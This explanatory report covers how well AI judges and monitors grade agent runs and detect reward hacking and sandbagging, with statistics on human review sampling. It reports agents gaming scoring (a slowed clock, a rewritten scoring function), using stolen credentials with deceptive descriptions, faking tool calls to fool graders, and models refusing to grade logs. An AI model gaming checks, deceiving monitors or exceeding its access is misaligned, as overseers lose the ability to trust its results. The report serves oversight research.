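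Giving a judge tools to search the recording did not always help it look past appearances. GPT-5.5 improved from 68.6% to 80.9% with tools, but Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 77.6% to 70.4%.

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on even smaller differences between runs. The runs came from agents that search for sources and write research reports. A model inserted a single failure into one step or passage of each run and left the rest unchanged, and two annotators checked every pair. A judge then scored the original and the damaged version separately, and succeeded if it gave the original a higher score. The best judges succeeded on 45.7% of the reasoning failures, 54.5% of the tool-use failures and 47.5% of the failures in the final reports.

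The test counts a tie as a miss, so those figures can fall below 50% without the judge doing worse than chance. Qwen3-32B did not score the original higher in any of the 140 reasoning pairs, most likely because it gave both versions the same score. The test measures whether a judge's score responds to one small fault, which matters a great deal when the score is used to train an agent and less when it only separates good runs from bad.

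The same judges improved when they graded one step at a time. GPT-5.4 went from 37% to 56% on the reasoning failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24% to 55%. They could detect many of these faults but had missed them in a long, otherwise sound run. However, a judge that sees only one step may not detect that the agent has drifted off topic.

### The evidence is not in the transcript

A judge that reads the record perfectly can still be wrong if the record leaves out what happened. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the task, the agent's trajectory and the final result for 40 runs. They asked it whether each run involved reward hacking, which is cheating that raises a score without doing the task. The model was right 36.4% of the time. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the real cases and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs.

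Zheng and colleagues' human annotators had more to go on. Their labels cite several kinds of evidence, each of which answers a different question.

| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The transcript | What the agent attempted |
| The scoring program's source code | Which attempts could have affected the score |
| The record of the outcome | Whether an attempt did affect it |
| The machine's set-up and the task's configuration | Whether the opportunity existed at all |

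Some agents, for example, tried to exploit a file that the scoring program never used. The annotators could tell only because they had the scoring program's output and the reward records. Without those records, an expert would have to guess, just as an automated judge does, so the 36.4% doesn't measure a difference in ability between people and models.

BenchShield itself collects evidence from the machine that hosts the evaluation. It was right on 96% of the runs for which it reached a verdict. It reached no verdict on 18 of the 144 runs, and counting those as errors lowers the figure to 84%. Of the 60 runs that contained an exploit, it correctly identified 50. The 144 runs were also a different sample, built from reference solutions, replayed exploits and agents guided to work honestly, so the increase from 36% to 96% overstates the effect of the extra evidence.

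Machine records can also miss violations. In one task, an agent had to write a program that plans the movements of a walking robot. Its program also rewrote the robot's description so that the robot weighed almost nothing, which made nearly any movement pass the physical checks. This change happened only after the agent's run, when the scoring program executed the agent's code, so the log of the agent's actions contained no violation. A language model caught the trick by reading the program and its edit history.

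An accuracy of 36.4% is also strange for a judge that merely lacks information, since guessing would average 50%. But with only 40 runs, a judge that guessed could score that low by chance. The test is too small to show that transcripts are useless for detecting cheating, particularly when other judges have done well using transcripts alone.

### Judges that come close to experts

The best evidence for transcript-only judges comes from MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), METR's dataset of 10,919 runs by 21 models. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 runs by hand, and METR tested its monitors only on those. The best monitor, GPT-5, had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking. The best AUROC for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) was 0.91. When METR set the cut-off so that 5% of harmless runs raised an alarm, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and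 78% of the sandbagging.

The way METR found its examples probably made them easier to detect. It found the dataset's only 103 natural cases of reward hacking through unusual scores, model-assisted searches and keywords such as "cheating" and "exploit", then reviewed each one. A case in which an agent cheated quietly and got an ordinary score would be less likely to enter the dataset. The sandbagging cases come largely from runs in which METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, and METR acknowledges that many of them are obvious. Hiding the agent's private reasoning had little effect on how well reward hacking was detected but made sandbagging noticeably harder to detect, since sandbagging may leave no trace in the agent's actions.

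The monitors also missed some blatant cases. One agent that was asked to make a program run faster slowed the scoring program's clock by a factor of 1,000. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of zero and praised the agent's legitimate improvements. In an evaluation of GPT-5, METR's monitors missed several other obvious cases, which METR later found by other means.

METR's monitors are models from 2025. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a harder test with newer models. Its benchmark, HackBench, has 169 long research runs that all contain reward hacking, and the monitor must name the exact commands responsible. A typical run has about a million characters and 264 commands, one of which is a hack. In 128 of the runs, a model inserted the hack and altered the later outputs to match. Two other models checked the result, and people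 settled their disagreements. The other 41 runs contain hacks that occurred naturally. A model screened runs for these hacks and people audited what it found, so any that the model overlooked are missing from the benchmark.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7% | 54.6% | 52.5% |
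| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 57.9% | 50.9% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, which Li, Jin and colleagues calculate for each run and then average. Finding nearly three-quarters of the offending commands in such long records is impressive, and few people would do it quickly, but more than a quarter are still missed. A monitor gets no credit for flagging the wrong command, even though the flag might have alerted a human reader to a run worth checking. Because every run contains a hack, the test can't measure how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent. The newer model did better than its predecessor in both the Claude and the GPT pair, by 12 points in one and 2 in the other.

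Judges have come closer to people on ordinary success and failure. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* covers 931 runs by four phone agents. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, with two to four students on each, and discussed their disagreements before settling on a label. Before that discussion, pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with 48 screenshots from each run, matched the final labels 90.9% of the time. This is plain accuracy, but a judge that called every run a success would have scored only 53%.

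As in *MM-ToolSandBox*, the two percentages measure different things, but the best judge was clearly doing nearly the same job as the annotators. It used the researchers' simple baseline prompt, and more elaborate methods were often no better. Across all combinations of method and model, accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. One model failed too many good runs, while another passed too many bad ones. iOSWorld's judge also agreed substantially with people about phone tasks.

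Phone tasks may suit automated judges because the screen usually shows whether the alarm is set or the message sent. The phone runs are also a fairly ordinary mix of successes and failures, whereas AgentHorizon, HackBench and REFLECT all contain faults that were designed to be hard to notice or selected partly because other models had trouble with them. Evaluators whose agents mostly fail in obvious ways can expect results like those on phone tasks, while those looking for skilful cheating should expect results closer to HackBench's.

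### What experts miss

Studies that use human labels as the reference can't show human mistakes unless someone checks the labels separately. The ordering-agent study included such a check on 80 conversations. Two annotators labelled them independently, without seeing the judge's scores or notes, and agreed on 72 (90%, kappa 0.61). One annotator flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator caught a real defect that the other missed.

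If the eight shared flags were also genuine, at least 15 of the conversations were defective, and the second annotator found only eight or nine of them. A careful person looking for defects therefore had a sensitivity of 60% at best. The researchers reasonably treat their human counts as a minimum. They do not report how the built-in judge did on the same 80 conversations, so we can't tell whether it would have caught the defects the second annotator missed.

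Experts also struggle to confirm that a run is good. In AgentHorizon, people recorded 850 runs while trying to follow the instructions correctly. Reviewers excluded 327 of these because they could not tell whether the run had satisfied its instruction. The remaining 523 are presumably the clearer ones. AgentHorizon did not measure agreement between independent annotators, so it has no human score to compare with GPT-5.5's 80.9%.

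These results weaken the case for simply ranking experts above judges. People and judges also often work under different conditions. In BenchShield, the annotators had evidence that the judge lacked, and in the ordering-agent study they had categories that it lacked. The gap was small in the phone study, where conditions were more equal. A fair comparison would give both the same records and rubric, and would include an independent check on the final label.

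### Can a judge find what nobody taught it to look for?

Automated judges can find problems that no one has described to them. The ordering agent's judge wrote 114 notes about carts and confirmations without having a category for either. Li, Jin and colleagues describe a possible second example. They had a model review newly built benchmarks against five broad criteria, such as correctness and feasibility. The model reported that some supposedly neutral files gave away the answers, and that a file cited as a book chapter was an exact copy of a website's home page. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers had introduced the review partly to catch fabricated sources, and the model's instructions may have mentioned such faults.

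Specifying what to look for doesn't always help an automated judge find it. The monitor that overlooked the slowed clock had named this very trick, writing that the agent had not been "mocking timers". One of Advani's prompts gave judges a checklist of things to verify, but their scores barely changed. The Harbor-Index judge had a definition of "unverified claim" but used the label about a tenth as often as it should have.

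A judge may therefore fail to report a problem either because it wasn't asked about it or because it didn't detect it. An evaluator can find out which by asking the same judge about the same runs in several ways. In an invented example, experts found 50 runs in which the billing agent left the newer currency library installed.

| What the judge receives | Runs in which it reports the library |
|---|---|
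| The run, and the question "What went wrong here?" | 15 of 50 |
| The run, and the question "Did the agent leave behind a change that the repair did not need?" | 38 of 50 |
| The same question, plus the installation step and a list of what is still installed | 47 of 50 |

The judge misses 23 of these cases only because the rubric doesn't cover them, and adding a line to it would recover them. It misses another nine because it overlooks the step or lacks the final state of the machine, so the evaluator should try grading in smaller pieces or supplying more records. The last three may need a better model, or the experts may have labelled them wrongly. The evaluator should also test the new rubric line on some clean runs. If the judge reports a leftover library in 20 of 50 clean runs, the new line has mainly made it more likely to report the problem whether or not it is there.

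The open question can also help find failures that the experts missed. When a judge describes a problem that the experts did not record, somebody should reread that run, because the second annotator's record in the ordering-agent study suggests that some of these reports will be right.

### Judging what is worth measuring

Finding a fault in a finished run is a narrower task than deciding what a good evaluation should contain. To test the second task, Li, Jin and colleagues had an agent built on the model Muse Spark 1.1 create benchmarks over ten rounds of revision, with varying amounts of human direction. Other models then attempted each benchmark, and lower scores meant it was harder. A reviewing model rejected versions that were hard only because they were broken.

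When the agent worked alone and chose its own topic, Claude Opus 5 scored 98% on the benchmark it produced. When the agent worked from a one-sentence request for a test of whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms of a paper, Opus 5 scored 83%. The score fell to 66% when a researcher wrote a detailed specification for the same topic and chose the sources. On a second topic, research ideas that others had already tried and abandoned, the detailed specification lowered the score only from 91% to 84%.

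Human advice also helped partway through. After five rounds of revision, Muse Spark still scored above 92% on a third benchmark, about bugs that quietly spoil a model's training. The researchers then let one copy of the agent continue alone and gave the other copy three instructions, including one to use complete programs instead of short excerpts. Muse Spark's final score was 88% on the version the agent revised alone and 64% on the version it revised with the instructions.

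Each comparison used very few runs, and the detailed specification supplied source material as well as judgement, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the researcher's sense of what was worth testing. Difficulty is also only part of a benchmark's value. Li, Jin and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve, but they think nobody yet knows how to delegate the judgement of which problems are worth making difficult, even though their reviewing model was good at finding flaws in problems already chosen.

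## Choosing which runs people read, and when to test the judge again

The experts in Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit needed about 11 minutes to read a run. At that pace, 100 hours of expert time covers about 545 runs, while a large evaluation may produce 10,000. A team therefore has to choose which runs people read, and that choice limits what the team can learn from their reading.

| Runs to read | What readers tend to find | What the team can estimate |
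|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | Real cases and false alarms | The share of flags that are right |
| Judges disagree | Unclear rules, borderline conduct | Which of two judges is more accurate |
| Judge reports low confidence | Vague definitions, missing evidence | No overall rate |
| Surprising score | Broken tasks, shortcuts, scoring faults | No overall rate |
| Random sample of unflagged runs | Failures that the judge missed | An upper limit on how many it missed |

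Experts can compare the accuracy of two judges by reading only the runs on which the judges disagree. When two judges give different answers to a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose an old and a new judge differ on 150 of 10,000 runs, and experts side with the new one on 105 of these and the old one on 45. The new judge is right on 60 more runs, so it is 0.6 percentage points more accurate. Both judges may still be wrong about many of the other 9,850 runs, as *RideWay*'s judges made more errors in their unanimous verdicts than in their split ones.

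A judge's low confidence is a weaker guide to which runs people should read. Dubois and colleagues suggest having the judge rate its confidence and reviewing the low-confidence cases, but they warn that models can be poorly calibrated. A judge that accepts an agent's false report will probably also give a high confidence rating, so this method would not send the run to a person. Dubois and colleagues also suggest running a model, a keyword search and fixed rules side by side, since each may catch different patterns. Two versions of one model are more likely to miss the same things.

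### What 686 flags cost

Suppose that 2% of the 10,000 runs involve cheating, and the judge has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Cheating | No cheating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 196 | 490 | 686 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 9,310 | 9,314 |

This is a very good judge, yet 71% of its flags are false alarms. Reading all the flagged runs would take about 126 hours, including 90 hours on honest runs. If only 0.2% of runs involved cheating, the judge would still raise about 519 flags, and only one in 26 would be correct.

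A team that wants to remove every detected case from its scores has to read all 686 flagged cases. If it only wants to estimate how many flags are right, it can read a random 200 in 37 hours. About 57 of those would be real, which implies roughly 160 to 230 real cases among the 686.

The team could also skip the reading and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to the judge's flag rate of 6.86%. But when cheating is rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's exact specificity. It is just under 1% if specificity is 94%, 2% if it is 95%, and 3% if it is 96%. Few calibration sets are large enough to estimate specificity that precisely.

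### What 300 clean runs prove

Next, the team reads 300 random unflagged runs and finds no cheating. If a share $p$ of the unflagged runs contain cheating, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$, the same formula as for saturation. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so the team can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the 9,314 unflagged runs, or roughly 93, contain cheating. The real number is four, but the team doesn't know that. It can't rule out that the judge caught only 196 of 289 cases, a sensitivity of 68%.

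The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. To lower it to 0.1%, the experts would have to read about 3,000 runs, which would take 550 hours. If a spot check of 20 runs finds no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, so a check that small can rule out a common problem but not a rare one. The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every bad run. If the reader notices only 60% of them, the most that one careful annotator of the ordering agent can have managed, the limit rises from 93 runs to about 154.

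Small samples can be pooled over time. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week from the company's monitoring of its internal coding agents. These are probably not a random sample, but if they were, and all were clean, one week would rule out only problem rates above about 10%, while a year would rule out rates above 0.2%. The weeks can be pooled only while the agent and its work stay much the same, and companies now replace their models several times a year.

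With 545 readings, the team could read 200 flagged runs and 300 unflagged ones, leaving 45 for disagreements and surprising scores. This split suits a judge with a settled rubric. While the experts are still changing their rulings, the team should move most of the 300 readings from unflagged runs to disputed and surprising ones, because there is little point in measuring how often a judge misapplies a rule that may soon change.

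### Newer auditors and their false alarms

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), Hall and Thompson asked whether models can do this work at the scale at which companies will use agents. They repeated METR's tests on MALT, its dataset of human-labelled runs, using two of the original models (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They added a dataset of risky actions by agents working for users outside the laboratory.

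With the cut-off set so that 5% of harmless runs in METR's data raised an alarm, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. METR's best monitors had caught 87% and 78% at the same false-alarm rate. Models have apparently become better at detecting reward hacking, but hardly any better at detecting sandbagging. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had changed the function that scored its program so that any submission would pass, and had explained the plan in its reasoning. Auditors would probably catch less of the cheating if it were less obvious than in MALT.

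Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every case, the more false alarms they had to sort through. They conclude that the auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance. The second conclusion is hard to dispute, because at a 5% false-alarm rate, a million honest runs would produce 50,000 alarms, and reading them at 11 minutes each would take one person more than four working years. For rare behaviours, the first conclusion holds only if the false-alarm rate is estimated accurately, so people would still have to read a sample of the flags.

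Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to grade the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Teams should count refused runs as ungraded. If their software treats a missing verdict as "no flag", the judge will seem to have cleared runs that it never assessed.

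### AI agents as investigators

METR's investigators gave AI agents a much broader job when they examined the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol read the roughly 1,300 transcripts, often with each agent directing many sub-agents. The investigation used about \$400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is around \$300 per transcript, although the credits also covered analysis of the message board that the attacking agents had used to coordinate.

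The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in segments, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote reports. The investigators themselves read many of the board's messages, as well as selected passages from the transcripts, most of which an agent had pointed out.

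They found several errors in the agents' work. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR had another AI agent review the episode, that agent showed the same bias. It suggested that the first analysis might have *overstated* the problem, because the attacker had approval from other agents on the message board.

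GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but could not rule this out.

The most convincing checks compared the agents' work with facts that METR could establish independently. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the agents estimated it from clues such as clock readings. METR hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from its neighbours, with a median error of 12 seconds. OpenAI then supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were correct to within a few minutes. To find out whether any transcripts were missing, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and had an agent search for who wrote them. The agent found the exact action that produced 93 of them and an author, or likely author, for six more.

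No such check exists for whether an analysis describes an agent's motives fairly. Somebody has to read the passage in context, and the investigators often lacked the time. Their AI readers read most of the transcripts for them but wrote well over a thousand pages of reports, more than the investigators could check. METR could make little use of the final results of three of the twelve sweeps.

### Tracing a label to its source

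People can check a claim faster when it links directly to the passage that supports it. CAISI has its reviewer models return message numbers for this reason. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool, mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, that builds a report around such links.

The analyst first writes a configuration for a family of evaluations that describes the task's context and defines each category. Transect then numbers the agent's outputs as turns. Some of its scanners copy recorded facts, such as token use or messages from a human operator, without calling a model. Others use one or more models to label what the agent was doing. The report places all of this on one timeline, and a reader who doubts a label can trace it to the turns it is based on.

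Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper. The agent launched sub-agents 79 times, and the run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them by the sub-agents. The timeline showed mostly operational work and writing, with little sustained effort to form hypotheses. A grade for the finished paper would not have revealed this. A reader who doubts the timeline can check whether the judge gave some of the work on hypotheses another label.

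Readers can follow a link to check a label, but the label may still be wrong. For example, Transect classifies sub-agents by their instructions, and a sub-agent told to verify the results may have done something else. The tool can also have a second model review labels with low confidence or low agreement, plus a random sample, though Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among models doesn't make a label correct.

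Their larger concern is that AI assistance gives analysts too much freedom. An analyst can choose the judge model, the rubric, the unit to label (a tool call, say, or a chain of actions) and the statistics, and can defend almost any combination. Three judges, two rubrics, two units and two cut-off scores make 24 possible analyses. If two agents behave alike and each of 24 independent analyses has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference, there is a 71% chance that at least one will. Real analyses would overlap, so the true figure would be lower. But an analyst who tries several and reports the most interesting one can mislead people without faking anything.

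Transect stores the definitions, the judges' identities and their individual answers so that others can re-examine the results. It also helps analysts test whether renaming a category, while keeping its definition, changes the labels. These records can't show analyses that someone ran elsewhere and discarded. The simplest protection is for analysts to write down their choices before they see the results and report any alternatives they try afterwards.

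### When to test again

A calibration result applies to one judge grading certain agents and tasks under one set of rulings. When any of these changes, the team should check whether its old expert labels are still usable, because that largely determines the cost of a new test.

| What changed | Are the old labels usable? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model or prompt | Yes | Run the new judge on the labelled runs and choose a new cut-off |
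| The agent | Only as a record of the old agent | Label a sample of the new agent's runs |
| A tool or task | For runs the change does not affect | Label runs that use the new tool or task |
| A ruling | Not where the ruling applies | Relabel those runs, then test the judge again |
| The agent starts writing for the grader | Only if the labels did not rely on what the agent wrote | Compare the transcripts with records the agent can't alter |

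Replacing the judge is the easiest change to test, provided that the team has kept its labels, as CAISI recommends, and did not use the same runs to tune the new judge. Dubois and colleagues advise retesting the entire set-up, since models respond differently to the same rubric and prompt. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* describes a test on 2,904 trajectories in which Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to judge failures more severely than Claude Sonnet and Opus. If a team sends every run with a severity of 7 or more to a person, a harsher judge will give people more runs to read even though the agents have not changed.

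Retesting the judge for a new agent takes more work, because somebody has to read the agent's runs. The need to retest is also easy to overlook, since the judge keeps producing verdicts as before. According to Help Net Security's article on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, a monitor keeps grading a new model against the old one until somebody updates its rules. The article adds that companies tend to drop monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. The next agent may be the first to break such a rule, so it would be wise to plant a violation and see whether the rule catches it before deleting the rule.

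Agents may also tailor their transcripts to the grader, as some did before the Hugging Face break-in while working on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark with some impossible tasks. They concluded from the benchmark's published paper that a model would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the secret flag. OpenAI was not using such a check, but the agents worked hard to defeat it. Many reasoned that they should not look at a flag that others had worked out, because it would then appear in their transcripts. Some found a way to make a tool call appear to run one command while the machine ran another. METR found no successful edits to earlier parts of a transcript, and no evidence that agents had manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer.

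A judge tested on agents that weren't hiding from it may do much worse on agents that are. Warning signs include an agent mentioning the grader in its reasoning and a sudden, unexplained drop in flags, which a team might otherwise welcome as an improvement.

### From a new finding to a tested criterion

METR's first sweep for deception missed the false tool calls. The investigators found some by chance while following up that sweep, then ran a new one for any tampering with transcripts. Within days, further analysis of the new results had found at least 96 successful cases, all small and obvious experiments. A team with more time can also measure how many cases the new search misses.

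Suppose an expert reading unflagged runs of the billing task notices that the agent set the test program to retry a failing test up to 50 times. The test has a random element and eventually passes. The expert writes a definition: "The agent changes how the tests run so that a failing test can pass without a repair." She also adds an example of a near miss, in which an agent reruns a test once to see whether the failure is random.

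To find more examples, the team then searches for any edit to the test settings, which returns 240 runs. This criterion is deliberately broad, like the ones CAISI uses to start a search. Reading the runs takes 44 hours, and the experts confirm 30 cases. They divide the runs by task, using half to write the rubric and half to test it. In the test half, the judge catches 13 of the 15 cases and wrongly flags four of the 105 harmless edits. Its sensitivity is 87%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 98%.

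The team can now apply the criterion to new runs. It can also apply it to old runs, but only if it has kept the trajectories, and some recorded passes may become failures. CAISI points out that outsiders could reassess the SWE-bench leaderboard after somebody discovered the version-history loophole, because the benchmark's organisers publish the logs of submitted runs.

All 30 examples came from a search for edited settings, so testing the judge on them can't show whether it would catch an agent that wrote a retry loop around the failing test. The experts therefore still have to read random unflagged runs after the new criterion is in place.

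### When the annotators change

Criteria drift can continue after the rubric is settled. Someone who has read 200 cheating runs may start to see cheating in clumsy but honest work, or may stop noticing minor violations. The team can detect this by putting previously graded reference runs back into the reading queue every few months, without marking them as repeats.

Suppose annotators mark 10% of new runs as cheating in March and 18% in September. The agents may be cheating more, or the annotators may have become stricter. In March, the annotators also labelled 40 reference runs and marked eight as cheating. When they relabel the same 40 runs in September, they mark those eight and six more, so the annotators must have changed. If the six changes were random errors, they would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

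The judge will also seem to have changed. If it flags the original eight runs both times, its sensitivity on the reference set falls from 100% to 57%, even though its verdicts are the same. A team without reference runs might then rewrite a rubric that was working.

The next step is to check which annotators changed their labels. If one annotator accounts for all six new labels, the others can discuss the runs with that person. If everybody changed in the same direction, the group may have learned something, for example that a certain kind of edit is more harmful than it first appeared. The person responsible for the evaluation then has to choose between the old standard and the new one. Keeping the new standard means treating it as a changed ruling, so the runs have to be relabelled and the judge tested again. If the old standard is restored, the labels made since the annotators drifted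 need correcting, and the team can use the reference runs to estimate roughly when the drift began.

Annotators may remember the reference runs and repeat their old answers, which would hide the drift. The team can reduce this by choosing ordinary runs and replacing a few each time. Dubois and colleagues also recommend that raters not know what result the researcher expects, and that researchers who label their own runs randomise the order. The team can apply this advice by mixing flagged, unflagged and reference runs in a single queue, so that annotators can't guess the answer from the group a run came from.
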